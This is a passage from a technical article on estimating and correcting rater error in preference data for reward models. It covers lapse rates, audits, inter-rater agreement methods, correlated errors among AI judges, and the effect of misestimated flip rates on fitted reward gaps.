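Psychophysicists, who study how perception depends on the strength of a stimulus, estimate errors this way. They call an error unrelated to the stimulus a lapse. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes how lapses compress the curve of correct answers vertically and lower its ceiling, as in the central equation. Observers who lapse have to guess, so ε is half the lapse rate. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives an example in which a 5% lapse rate lowers the ceiling to 97.5%. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* assumes a lapse rate of 2% and gives 5% as its expected upper limit. That would put ε below 0.025, far less than the 0.16 calculated above, although comparing two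 long answers surely leaves more room for inattention than detecting a pattern on a screen.

Measuring lapses requires a very strong stimulus. For mice, *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* used lights about 16 times as bright as those used to find the threshold of vision. According to *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, mistakes on the easiest stimuli tested are not necessarily lapses, because the range of stimuli may have been too narrow or the observer too insensitive.

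Preference pairs have the same difficulty. The table compares raters who have a flip rate of 0.05 with error-free raters whose gaps are all 13% smaller.

| True gap | Recorded preference, ε = 0.05 | Recorded preference, no errors, gaps × 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.0% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| 6 | 94.8% | 99.5% |

At gaps of up to 2, the two groups differ by less than one percentage point. Even if the developer knew the gaps, they would need about 8,000 labels at a gap of 2 for the difference to reach two standard errors, compared with about 90 at a gap of 6.

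The developer doesn't know the reward gaps and has to estimate them from the same labels as the flip rate. The calculation also assumes that preference rates follow the logistic curve. Take the earlier answers A, B and C, with gaps of 2 between neighbours and 4 between A and C. Raters with ε = 0.1 record a preference for the better answer in 80.5% of comparisons between neighbours and 88.6% of comparisons between A and C. Under the logistic curve without errors, a rate of 80.5% for neighbours would imply 94.4% for A over C, so the developer could infer the errors from the shortfall. But preference rates might instead follow the Cauchy curve, ½ + arctan(gap)/π, which approaches 100% more slowly. In that case, 80.5% for neighbours would imply 89.2% for A over C without any errors. Distinguishing this from 88.6% would take about 9,000 comparisons of A with C.

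Developers can avoid some of this dependence by planting pairs with an obvious answer, which psychophysicists call catch trials. The experiment in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) included such pairs. People compared short clips of a delivery vehicle, for which hitting a sheep was highly undesirable. Of the 85 people who passed a comprehension test, 35 preferred hitting a sheep at least once, and the researchers removed all their data. They then added a constant chance of random answers to their models, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and were surprised to find no benefit. The filter may explain this, since it removed the people whose slips were easiest to see. It may also have removed many ordinary raters, because someone who slips on 5% of obvious pairs has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten.

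A slip rate estimated on obvious pairs may not apply to harder pairs or to other working conditions. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) derives lapses from a theory in which people are only as attentive as the reward justifies. In its simulated data, stronger incentives cut one lapse rate from 0.21 to 0.01 and also made choices more sensitive to the stimulus. If raters behave like this, better pay would change both ε and the scale of the reward gaps.

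Existing data can at least put an upper limit on the flip rate, ε. If ε is constant and the raters' errors are unrelated to the model's, the model's accuracy on held-out labels can't exceed 1 − ε in any group of pairs. An accuracy of 97% on the pairs with the largest predicted gaps would limit ε to 0.03. This only works if the grouping ignores which answer the rater chose. In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues instead sorted pairs by how far the model scored the recorded winner above the loser. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the top group and 16.4% in the bottom group. Rater errors on easy pairs end up in the bottom group, so the 95.6% is not an estimate of 1 − ε.

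A reward model trained without correcting for rater errors can be well calibrated to its labels even when some of them are mistakes. Anthropic found that its helpfulness model's predictions closely matched crowd workers' choices, but this doesn't show that the choices were free of errors.

Even a developer who knows ε can't tell exactly which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues consider a label that is equally likely to be flipped or not, on a pair whose true reward gap Δ is known. The best possible test is still wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), which is 12% at a gap of 2 and 0.2% at a gap of 6. Response times might help. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model in which the reward gap affects both the choice and the time it takes. A slow vote for the worse answer would then suggest a close call, while a fast one would suggest a mistake.

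### Labels without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no view for a label to record, correctly or incorrectly, though the discussion so far has assumed they do. The paper draws on survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

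One analysis of PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. It classed 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Because the cases were chosen for their inconsistency, these percentages don't describe preference data in general. A change in score also doesn't necessarily change which of two responses a rater prefers.

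In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, their scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. Less consistent raters also tended to be more lenient, and excluding them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Non-attitudes may need less correction than they appear to. If nobody prefers one greeting to another, the votes split evenly, and the ordinary loss correctly fits a reward gap of 0. But these votes inflate the estimate of ε if the developer includes them. Suppose 20% of pairs are of this kind and raters judge the other 80% perfectly. Two raters then agree 90% of the time, which gives ε = 0.05, and correcting with that rate would widen gaps that were already right. Forward correction suits pairs where careful raters have a clear preference but some raters answer at random.

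Constructed preferences can be close calls too. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. They object when the choice depends on the wording or the order of the answers, because the model should not learn those effects. The remedy in that case is better elicitation rather than correcting labels with a single flip rate.

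They also argue that a richer error model could not handle every case, because a label with no information about values needs different treatment from one whose information depends on the framing. The lenient bias is evidence against a constant, symmetric flip rate, but a model with unequal or item-dependent rates could represent it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

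### Disagreement as information

Other researchers think raters disagree because their preferences really do differ. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for disagreement caused by inattention, unclear guidelines or administrative mistakes, and treats disagreement that comes from beliefs and experience as signal. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic part.

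In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets with several raters per pair. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements the researchers examined and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or thought unimportant, played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and underspecified prompts, and that rater error is the smaller cause. However, they assigned the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the raters. Weber-Genzel and colleagues caution that such after-the-fact explanations may not match the annotators' reasons.

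Correcting disagreement does harm if it is a matter of taste. Suppose 70% of users always prefer a concise answer and 30% always prefer a detailed one. Two randomly chosen users agree 58% of the time, although each is consistent. A developer who treats the minority as mistaken and sets the error rate ε to 0.3 gets an infinite reward gap and a model that predicts that everyone prefers the concise answer. With ε = 0, the fitted gap is 0.85, which reproduces the 70% but would be the same if everyone mildly preferred the concise answer.

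Majority voting also exaggerates agreement. On MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average 66% probability of being preferred, compared with 58% for a model trained on every label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of rewards whose spread represents differences between users. Their method identified pairs on which raters diverge better than a standard reward model did, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

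A developer who accepts this view can still use forward correction, but ε should cover only slips, and repeated judgements by the same rater become more useful than agreement between raters. In the example of concise and detailed answers, asking the same raters again would reveal no reversals, and the developer would correctly leave the 30% minority in the data.

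## Estimating the error rates from audits and repeated ratings

A developer who has decided what counts as an error can measure raters' error rate in three ways: have a trusted reviewer relabel some of the items, have several raters label the same items, or infer the rate from patterns in the noisy labels alone. Relabelling costs the most but needs the weakest assumptions.

### Drawing the audit sample

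In an audit, the developer draws random pairs from the training data and gives them to a reviewer, who labels them without seeing the recorded labels. If the reviewer contradicts the recorded label in k of n pairs, k/n estimates the flip rate ε, with a standard error of √(ε(1 − ε)/n). For 400 pairs and ε = 0.2, the standard error is 0.02, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.24. Halving the interval's width takes 1,600 pairs. Some of the k disagreements are close calls that the reviewer happened to decide the other way, so a developer who wants to measure only slips can ask the reviewer to mark close calls and then exclude those pairs.

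Good/bad labels have two error rates, and each has its own denominator. A random audit of 400 answers from the earlier table of 1,000 would contain about 240 truly good answers and 160 truly bad ones. The standard error would be 0.019 for μ = 0.10 and 0.032 for ν = 0.20. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a better split for estimating the overall share of good answers. The ratio of truly bad to truly good answers in the audit should be about

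(1/q − 1) × √(ν/μ),

where q is the recorded share of good marks. In the example the ratio is 0.87, or 186 bad answers and 214 good ones. Since nobody knows the true labels in advance, Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, for instance ten answers of each kind, and use it to plan the rest.

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes an audit of an AI system that checks proofs. One qualified annotator labels 600 responses, and a second labels 180 of them without seeing the first annotator's labels. A third settles every disagreement, every low-confidence case and every response that an annotator found impossible to judge. A correction needs different error rates from the ones in this audit. For example, the audit's false-acceptance rate is the share of accepted proofs that the human rejects, whereas ν is the share of bad proofs that the system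 accepts. In the table of 1,000 answers, the false-acceptance rate is 80/620, or 13%, and ν is 80/400, or 20%.

Auditing only suspicious items greatly overestimates the error rate. Suppose every pair has a true reward gap of 2, the flip rate ε is 0.2, and the audit recovers the preference that the rater should have recorded. Raters record the lower-scoring answer as better in 27% of pairs, and 65% of those labels are errors. Only 3% of the remaining labels are errors. A developer who audited only the labels that contradict the reward model would therefore estimate ε at 0.65 instead of 0.2.

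Suspicious items still deserve extra attention, provided that the developer weights each group's error rate by its share of the data. Auditing 200 pairs from each group gives an overall error rate of 0.27 × 0.65 + 0.73 × 0.03 = 0.20, with a standard error of 0.013. A simple random audit of 400 pairs would have a standard error of 0.020.

### Borrowing rates from other data

An internal audit samples the dataset that needs correcting, while an external audit takes error rates from other data, such as last year's project or a published study. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* (Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues, 2022) accepts external rates if the two populations are exchangeable. For preference data, that would mean similar raters, instructions, prompts and answers.

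The share of good answers may differ between the two datasets, which changes how often a good mark is right even if the rater's error rates stay the same. Suppose a rater marks 10% of good answers as bad (μ = 0.10) and 20% of bad answers as good (ν = 0.20). The rater's good marks are right 87% of the time in a batch where 60% of answers are good, but only 53% of the time in a batch where 20% are good, because there are more bad answers to mistake for good ones. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* (Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru, 2022) gives the general formula for medical databases.

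In the second batch, the rater marks 34% of answers good. A developer who carries over the first batch's figures, assuming that 87% of good marks and 16% of bad marks belong to good answers, would estimate the share of good answers at 40%, twice the true figure. The central equation with the original μ and ν gives (0.34 − 0.20)/0.70 = 20%, which is correct. Lee and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations where the audited data and the target data had different shares of correct answers.

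This only works if the rater's error rates are the same in both places, and Ii and colleagues caution that analysts should justify that assumption. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it with AI judges on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. For one judge, Mistral Large, 1 − μ − ν was 0.38 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on those from Gemma 3, which is hardly better than chance. In mathematics the two values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

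According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself, so its false-positive rate is higher for models that share its misconceptions. The paper advises measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it evaluates. For reward modelling, this suggests repeating the audit whenever a new language model starts to write the answers, even if the raters stay the same. Goldstein and colleagues go further and consider different error rates in different groups the most defensible default assumption, because audits are usually too small to rule them out.

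### Fitting audited and unaudited items together

The developer can estimate the flip rate ε before training the reward model, or estimate it jointly with the rewards. In the joint fit, an unaudited pair contributes the forward-corrected loss. An audited pair contributes the ordinary loss on its trusted label, plus −log(1 − ε) if the recorded label matches the trusted one or −log ε if it doesn't. This likelihood remains valid even if the developer chose which pairs to audit by their recorded labels or the model's scores, because it accounts for both labels of each audited pair.

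Statisticians have studied for decades how to combine a large error-prone dataset with a small validated one. Cheng and Hsueh (1999), in *Correcting bias due to misclassification in the estimation of logistic regression models*, compared several methods. In their small-sample simulations, a semiparametric method, which does not assume a particular form for the errors, was quite reliable. Gerlach and Stamey (2007), in *Bayesian model selection for logistic regression with misclassified outcomes*, also used the data to infer which variables affect the chance of an error.

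In a joint fit, a large set of unaudited pairs can outweigh the audit. Suppose 80 of 400 audited pairs are reversals. Moving ε from 0.20 to 0.25 raises the audit's part of the total loss by only 2.8. With 100,000 unaudited pairs, lowering their average loss by 0.00003 is enough to offset that increase, and a slight departure from the Bradley–Terry model could make this possible. The fitted ε would then compensate for the wrong curve. A developer can prevent this by fixing ε at the audit's estimate or keeping it within the audit's confidence interval. For AI judges, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds the true-positive and false-positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood fit.

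### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Epidemiologists call a trusted measure that has errors of its own an alloyed gold standard. In *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an "Alloyed Gold Standard"*, Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott (1997) prove that their correction for measurements of exposures such as diet and exercise has no bias if the errors of the trusted measure are uncorrelated with those of the usual one.

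Binary labels don't share this property, because their errors don't average out. Suppose raters err on 20% of pairs and the reviewer errs on 5%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 23% of pairs, and the audit overstates the flip rate. If the reviewer errs only where the rater has also erred, they disagree on 15%. If they never err on the same pair, they disagree on 25%. When the errors are independent and the developer knows the reviewer's error rate δ, the correction is

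ε = (disagreement rate − δ) / (1 − 2δ),

which here is (0.23 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.20.

To measure the reviewer's own errors, the developer can mix in items with known answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did this in an audit of image labels. On the control images, the annotator never called a correct label wrong but accepted 29% of the wrong labels. The paper therefore divided the observed share of wrong labels by 0.71, which would turn an observed 20% into 28%. But the 29% comes from only 14 wrong labels, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 55%. The corrected share in this example could therefore be anywhere from 23% to 44%.

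The paper also tested AI judges as auditors. On one set of images, the judges flagged only 1 of the 14 labels that the annotator had considered wrong. Their true-positive rate was just 0.06 higher than their false-positive rate. Any correction would divide by this difference, and such a small divisor makes the result unstable.

An AI judge has to be quite accurate to be worth using as an auditor, since the developer needs human labels to measure its errors and could use those labels for the audit instead. Lee and colleagues show that if the true flip rate is 0.2 and the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong labels, it must be correct at least 89% of the time. Below that, the human labels alone give a more precise estimate, even if the AI labels are free and unlimited. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers,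 and none was accurate enough to beat human labels at estimating win rates. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Recovering the rates from agreement

The agreement rates among three raters are enough to estimate each rater's flip rate without trusted labels, as long as each pair of responses has one correct answer and the raters make mistakes independently. Suppose their flip rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The first two raters then agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%.

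To work backwards, let a = 1 − 2ε for each rater. Twice an agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of the two raters' values of a, so

a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32 and a₂a₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8 and ε₁ = 0.1. Then a₂ = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, which give flip rates of 0.2 and 0.3. The negative root, a₁ = −0.8, fits equally well and corresponds to flip rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The developer has to rule it out by assuming the raters are right more often than wrong. Two raters are not enough, because one agreement rate can't determine two flip rates.

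This method needs more data than an audit. If all three raters label 400 pairs, the standard error of ε₁ is 0.04, compared with 0.015 when a perfect reviewer checks the first rater's 400 labels. Matching the audit's standard error would take about 2,800 pairs.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved the general problem in the context of compiling patient records. Their model gives each rater a separate misclassification matrix. The algorithm alternates between two steps, like the expectation–maximization version of forward correction, but re-estimates the raters' matrices instead of a regression. It can start from the majority vote.

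The resulting labels can differ from a majority vote. If the first rater prefers A and the other two prefer B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.96, which is almost even. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which two of three annotators choose a category but the model gives it a probability of only 11%. The category is rare, the two who chose it often do so wrongly, and the third seldom misses it.

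Close calls inflate these estimates, just as they inflated the flip rate inferred from two raters' agreement. If every pair has a true gap of 2 and each rater's preference is a separate draw from the Bradley–Terry model, the same calculation gives flip rates of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.35. The ratios between the three values of a are still correct, so the estimates rank the raters correctly by reliability even when they are too high.

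### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined the two ideas in a method called Crowd-BT. It uses the Bradley–Terry model for close calls and gives each rater a separate flip rate. The chance that rater k records a preference for A is

(1 − ε_k)σ(Δ) + ε_kσ(−Δ),

which is forward correction with a different ε for each rater. Labels from a rater with ε_k = 0.5 have no effect on the scores, because the formula gives 0.5 whatever the gap is. If ε_k is close to 1, the method reverses the rater's labels. Raters don't have to judge the same pairs, since the scores connect their judgements. This suits preference data, which often has only one label per pair.

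The scores and flip rates depend on each other, so Chen and colleagues alternate between them, holding one fixed while they fit the other. The likelihood can have several peaks, so the starting point matters. They recommend setting every flip rate to zero at the start if most raters are good, and otherwise basing the starting rates on each rater's results on a few pairs with known answers. They also add one imaginary win and one imaginary loss for every item against a reference item, which stops the score gap between two groups of items from growing without limit when one group never loses to the other.

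When no expert is available, Chen and colleagues suggest treating a pair's correct label as known if more than ten raters have judged the pair and at least 90% agree. Such pairs may be a reasonable starting point, but they can't serve as an audit, because at most 10% of their labels can disagree with the majority. The average flip rate measured on them therefore can't exceed 0.1, however careless the raters are on other pairs.

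A developer also needs many checked labels to judge one rater. Distinguishing a flip rate of 0.1 from one of 0.2, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 130 checked pairs with definite answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proves a lower limit on the errors of any such test, and this limit rises as careful and careless raters become more alike. If a rater has labelled only a few dozen pairs, pulling the estimate towards the average of all raters is therefore safer.

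### When raters make the same mistakes

The agreement method can give badly wrong estimates when raters share mistakes. In the three-rater example, the second and third raters would both err on 6% of pairs if their mistakes were independent. Suppose they both err on 12% instead, perhaps because both favour long answers, while their individual flip rates stay at 0.2 and 0.3. They now agree on 74% of pairs instead of 62%, and the calculation gives flip rates of 0.22, 0.08 and 0.22 for the three raters. The second rater appears to be the best, although the first is, and the first rater's estimated flip rate is more than twice the true one.

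The three estimates fit the three agreement rates exactly, so the data contain no sign of the problem. A fourth rater would add three agreement rates and only one unknown, which would allow a partial check.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates labelling errors into momentary lapses, lasting differences between people and the difficulty of the item. Asking the same person twice reveals the lapses, and comparing people also reveals the lasting differences. But if an item misleads everyone, repeated ratings agree and don't reveal the error. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project to label names in text in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

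AI judges share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges from five open-weight models with two prompts each, and compared their choices on preference pairs with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar problem with panels of commercial models.

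More accurate judges were even less independent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies did not help much, since the correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

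If two equally accurate judges have flip rate ε and error correlation ρ, they disagree on a fraction 2ε(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) of pairs. The last column below shows the flip rate that a developer would infer from this disagreement by assuming independent errors.

| Judges | Dataset | Flip rate against trusted labels | Error correlation | Flip rate inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | RewardBench | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
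| Three Gemini models | RewardBench | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | RewardBench | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Five open-weight models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Three Gemini models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

Some of the correlation among the best judges may come from mistakes in the trusted labels. When a trusted label is wrong, every judge that chooses the better answer appears to make the same error. If 3% of the trusted labels were wrong, three judges that are each right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes would appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the trusted labels hardly changed the correlation among their ten open-weight judges. That test is less informative about the frontier judges, because they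 make so few errors that a few wrong labels matter much more.

The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07 on RewardBench, so the agreement method should work better with a human, a frontier model and a smaller open model than with three frontier models. The developer would still have to check on trusted labels that the human's errors are independent of the models' errors.

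*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to AI judges and notes that the model assumes the judges' errors are independent given the true label. It also points out that a panel shows zero disagreement whether its judges are unanimously right or unanimously wrong. So the developer still needs a small set of trusted labels, even when it can buy many cheap opinions.

### Using the noisy labels alone

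If we know the true labels of some items for certain, we can estimate the error rates directly from the labels raters gave them, as we can estimate ε from the obvious pairs discussed earlier. Machine-learning researchers call such items anchor points. For good/bad labels, μ is the chance that a rater marks an answer bad when every careful rater would approve of it, and ν is the chance that a rater marks a hopeless answer good.

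Patrini and colleagues train a network on the noisy labels with the ordinary loss, find the item with the highest predicted probability for each class, and read the error rates from the predictions for that item. They prove that this recovers the whole misclassification matrix if every class has an item that certainly belongs to it and the network predicts the noisy labels accurately. Because a single extreme prediction can be a fluke, they usually take the 97th percentile instead of the maximum. They then train again with the correction.

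Either condition can fail in reward modelling. If the best answer has only a 95% chance of being truly good and the worst has a 5% chance, the method estimates μ as 0.135 when it is 0.10, and ν as 0.235 when it is 0.20. An overconfident network makes the estimates too low. If it has memorised its training labels and predicts some of them with 99% confidence, the estimated flip rate is about 0.01, whatever the true rate is. Predictions on held-out pairs would reduce that problem, but only if the model's most confident predictions are well calibrated.

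The method gave uneven results in Patrini and colleagues' experiments. On the film reviews with error rates of 40% and 5%, forward correction in one network reached 73% accuracy with estimated rates and 81% with known rates. In a second network, estimated rates worked almost as well as known ones (84.2% and 84.7% accuracy). On images with 100 classes and 60% of labels wrong, estimated rates gave 16% accuracy, slightly worse than no correction, while known rates gave 68%. Patrini and colleagues suspect the cause was too few images per class.

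Another approach uses the shape of the logistic curve to estimate the error rates without trusted labels. The software package COMBO, which Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2025) describe in *COMBO and COMMA*, estimates the regression and the error rates together in this way. It also allows the error rates to depend on known characteristics. With constant error rates and one predictor, there are four unknowns (the intercept, the slope, μ and ν), so the predictor must take at least four different values.

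Because of label switching, the fit can end at the true solution or at its mirror image, and different runs of a Bayesian sampler can end at different ones. Averaging a coefficient of 1 from one run with −1 from another would give 0, which matches neither solution. COMBO therefore calculates the average of 1 − μ − ν for each solution and keeps the solution with the larger average. This again assumes that μ + ν is below 1, at least on average.

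In simulations with 1,000 people, an average sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 88%, Hochstedler Webb and Wells estimated the main coefficient with a bias of 1% or 5%, depending on the algorithm. Assuming perfect specificity gave a bias of 20%. The simulated data came from the same kind of model that the software fits, so these results don't show what happens when the model's curve is wrong.

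That is the main danger for preference pairs. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have true gaps of 2 between neighbours and 4 between A and C. If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and ε = 0.2, about 1,900 noisy comparisons, half of them between A and C, are enough to estimate ε with a standard error of 0.02. That is as precise as an audit of 400 pairs and probably much cheaper. But if preferences follow the Cauchy curve and raters never err, the same fit gives a flip rate of 0.07. More comparisons would narrow the confidence interval around 0.07 without moving it towards zero.

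## What happens when the estimated rates are wrong

If an audit of 400 pairs finds 80 reversals, the true flip rate could still be between 0.16 and 0.24. Developers who skip the audit have to rely on rules of thumb, which differ widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 0.05 to 0.2 for most real annotation noise, while Wang and colleagues cite 0.2 to 0.4. To see the effect of a wrong value, assume for now that every pair has the same true flip rate ε, and let ε̂ be the rate the developer uses.

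### From the assumed rate to the fitted gap

With many labels for one pair, forward and backward correction both choose the gap at which the predicted preference rate matches the recorded rate q:

**fitted gap = log[(q − ε̂) / (1 − q − ε̂)].**

When the true gap is 2 and the true flip rate is ε = 0.2, raters record a preference for the better answer 72.8% of the time. Assuming a flip rate of 0.1 gives a fitted gap of 1.30, and assuming 0.25 gives 3.10. An assumed rate of 0.3 has no solution, because raters who err 30% of the time would record a preference for the better answer at most 70% of the time. The model then keeps widening the gap throughout training. The table shows the fitted gaps for four true gaps, all with ε = 0.2.

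| Assumed rate ε̂ | True gap 0.5 | True gap 1 | True gap 2 | True gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.83 |
| 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 1.63 | 2.52 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.24 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 2.74 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 1.25 | 3.10 | no limit |
| 0.30 | 0.77 | 1.71 | no limit | no limit |

Overestimating the error rate can cause larger errors than underestimating it because the worse answer gets few votes. At a true gap of 2, that answer gets 27.2% of the votes, and subtracting an assumed error rate of 20% leaves 7.2 points in the denominator of the formula. Raising the assumed rate by 5 points cuts this remainder to 2.2 points, less than a third of its size, while lowering the rate by 5 points increases it to 12.2, less than double. An underestimate can at worst leave the gap uncorrected at 0.99, but the error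 from an overestimate has no limit. An assumed rate of 24.8% produces as large an error as no correction at all, and at a true gap of 4, a rate of 21% is enough to do so.

Near the true rate, a small error in ε̂ changes the fitted gap by

(e^Δ − e^(−Δ)) / (1 − 2ε)

times as much. This factor is 1.7 at a gap of 0.5, 12 at a gap of 2 and 91 at a gap of 4. The audit's interval of 0.16 to 0.24 therefore becomes an interval of 1.63 to 2.74 for a gap of 2. For a gap of 4, the interval starts at 2.52 and has no upper end. Estimating a gap of 4 as precisely as 400 audited pairs allow for a gap of 2 would take about 23,000 audited pairs. Small audits are risky even for moderate gaps. With 50 pairs, there is an 11% chance of finding 14 or more reversals, and the resulting rate of at least 0.28 gives a true gap of 2 no finite value.

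More training labels do not reduce the error that comes from wrong rate estimates. If 100,000 labels are all used to estimate a reward gap of 2, their sampling error contributes a standard error of only 0.02 to the fitted gap, while sampling error in the 400-pair audit contributes 0.24.

Comparisons with other answers limit the error somewhat. The earlier answers A, B and C have true gaps of 2 between neighbours and 4 between A and C. If raters compare all three pairs equally often and the developer assumes a rate of 0.25, the fitted gaps are 3.2, 3.2 and 6.4, so the gap between A and C is too large but finite. The data also suggest that the assumed rate is too high, because under that rate no recorded preference should exceed 75%, yet raters prefer A to C 79% of the time.

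For good/bad labels, the fitted score is log[(m − ν) / (1 − μ − m)], where m is the chance that an answer gets a good mark, and ν and μ are the assumed false-positive and false-negative rates. An error in the false-positive rate mainly distorts the scores of bad answers, and an error in the false-negative rate mainly distorts those of good answers. In the heart emoji example, satisfied users leave a heart 10% of the time, so a reply that satisfies 90% of users has a true score of 2.20 and gets a heart 9% of the time. A developer who believes that satisfied users leave a heart 15% of the time would give the reply a score of 0.41. One who believes the figure is 8% would get no finite score.

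### Is it safe to assume too high a rate?

Wang and colleagues claim that their version of the forward loss tolerates an overestimated flip rate. They prove that it reaches the correct optimum whenever the true rate is at or below the assumed one, and they advise developers to set the assumed rate high enough to cover any likely noise.

The proof relies on the assumption that careful raters always prefer the better answer. Under that assumption, the average corrected loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' rewards grows, which does no harm because no gap can be too large. The simulation relies on the same assumption. It uses a single pair of answers whose winner is certain, with flip rates of 20% and 40%.

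The claim does not hold for graded preferences. Suppose raters make no errors and 72.8% of them prefer A, so the true reward gap is 0.99. A developer who wrongly sets the flip rate to 0.2 will fit a gap of 2. No loss function could avoid this, because raters with a true gap of 2 who err 20% of the time would produce the same votes.

A formula in Wang and colleagues' own paper gives the same answer. In a separate proof, they derive the gap that minimises the loss when a share η of the votes goes to the worse answer:

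e^Δ = [1 − η(1 + a)] / [η(1 + a) − a], where a = ε̂/(1 − ε̂).

With η = 0.2715 and a = 0.25, the right-hand side is 7.39, which is e². That proof also shows that part of the claim still holds. For any assumed rate below one half, the fitted gap favours the answer that most raters recorded as better, so an overestimate does not reverse the order of a pair.

Wang and colleagues suggest that practitioners use the rescaled version of their loss with a = 0.8, which corresponds to a flip rate of 0.44. If the labels contain no errors, this setting inflates a reward gap of 0.1 to 0.97 and a gap of 0.2 to 2.91. Any gap above 0.22, which corresponds to a preference of about 56%, grows without limit, so the model learns to predict that preference as a certainty.

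Yet when Wang and colleagues ran DPO training on Anthropic's dialogue data, the rescaled loss did best with larger values of a, whether they flipped none, 20% or 40% of the labels. A likely reason is that at a = 0.8 the loss is almost proportional to σ(−Δ), which acts as a smooth count of the pairs that the model orders wrongly. With such a loss, the model can learn which answers are better while labels that strongly contradict it have little effect. The reported win rates reflect this ability, but they do not measure whether the size of a reward gap matches the strength of the preference.

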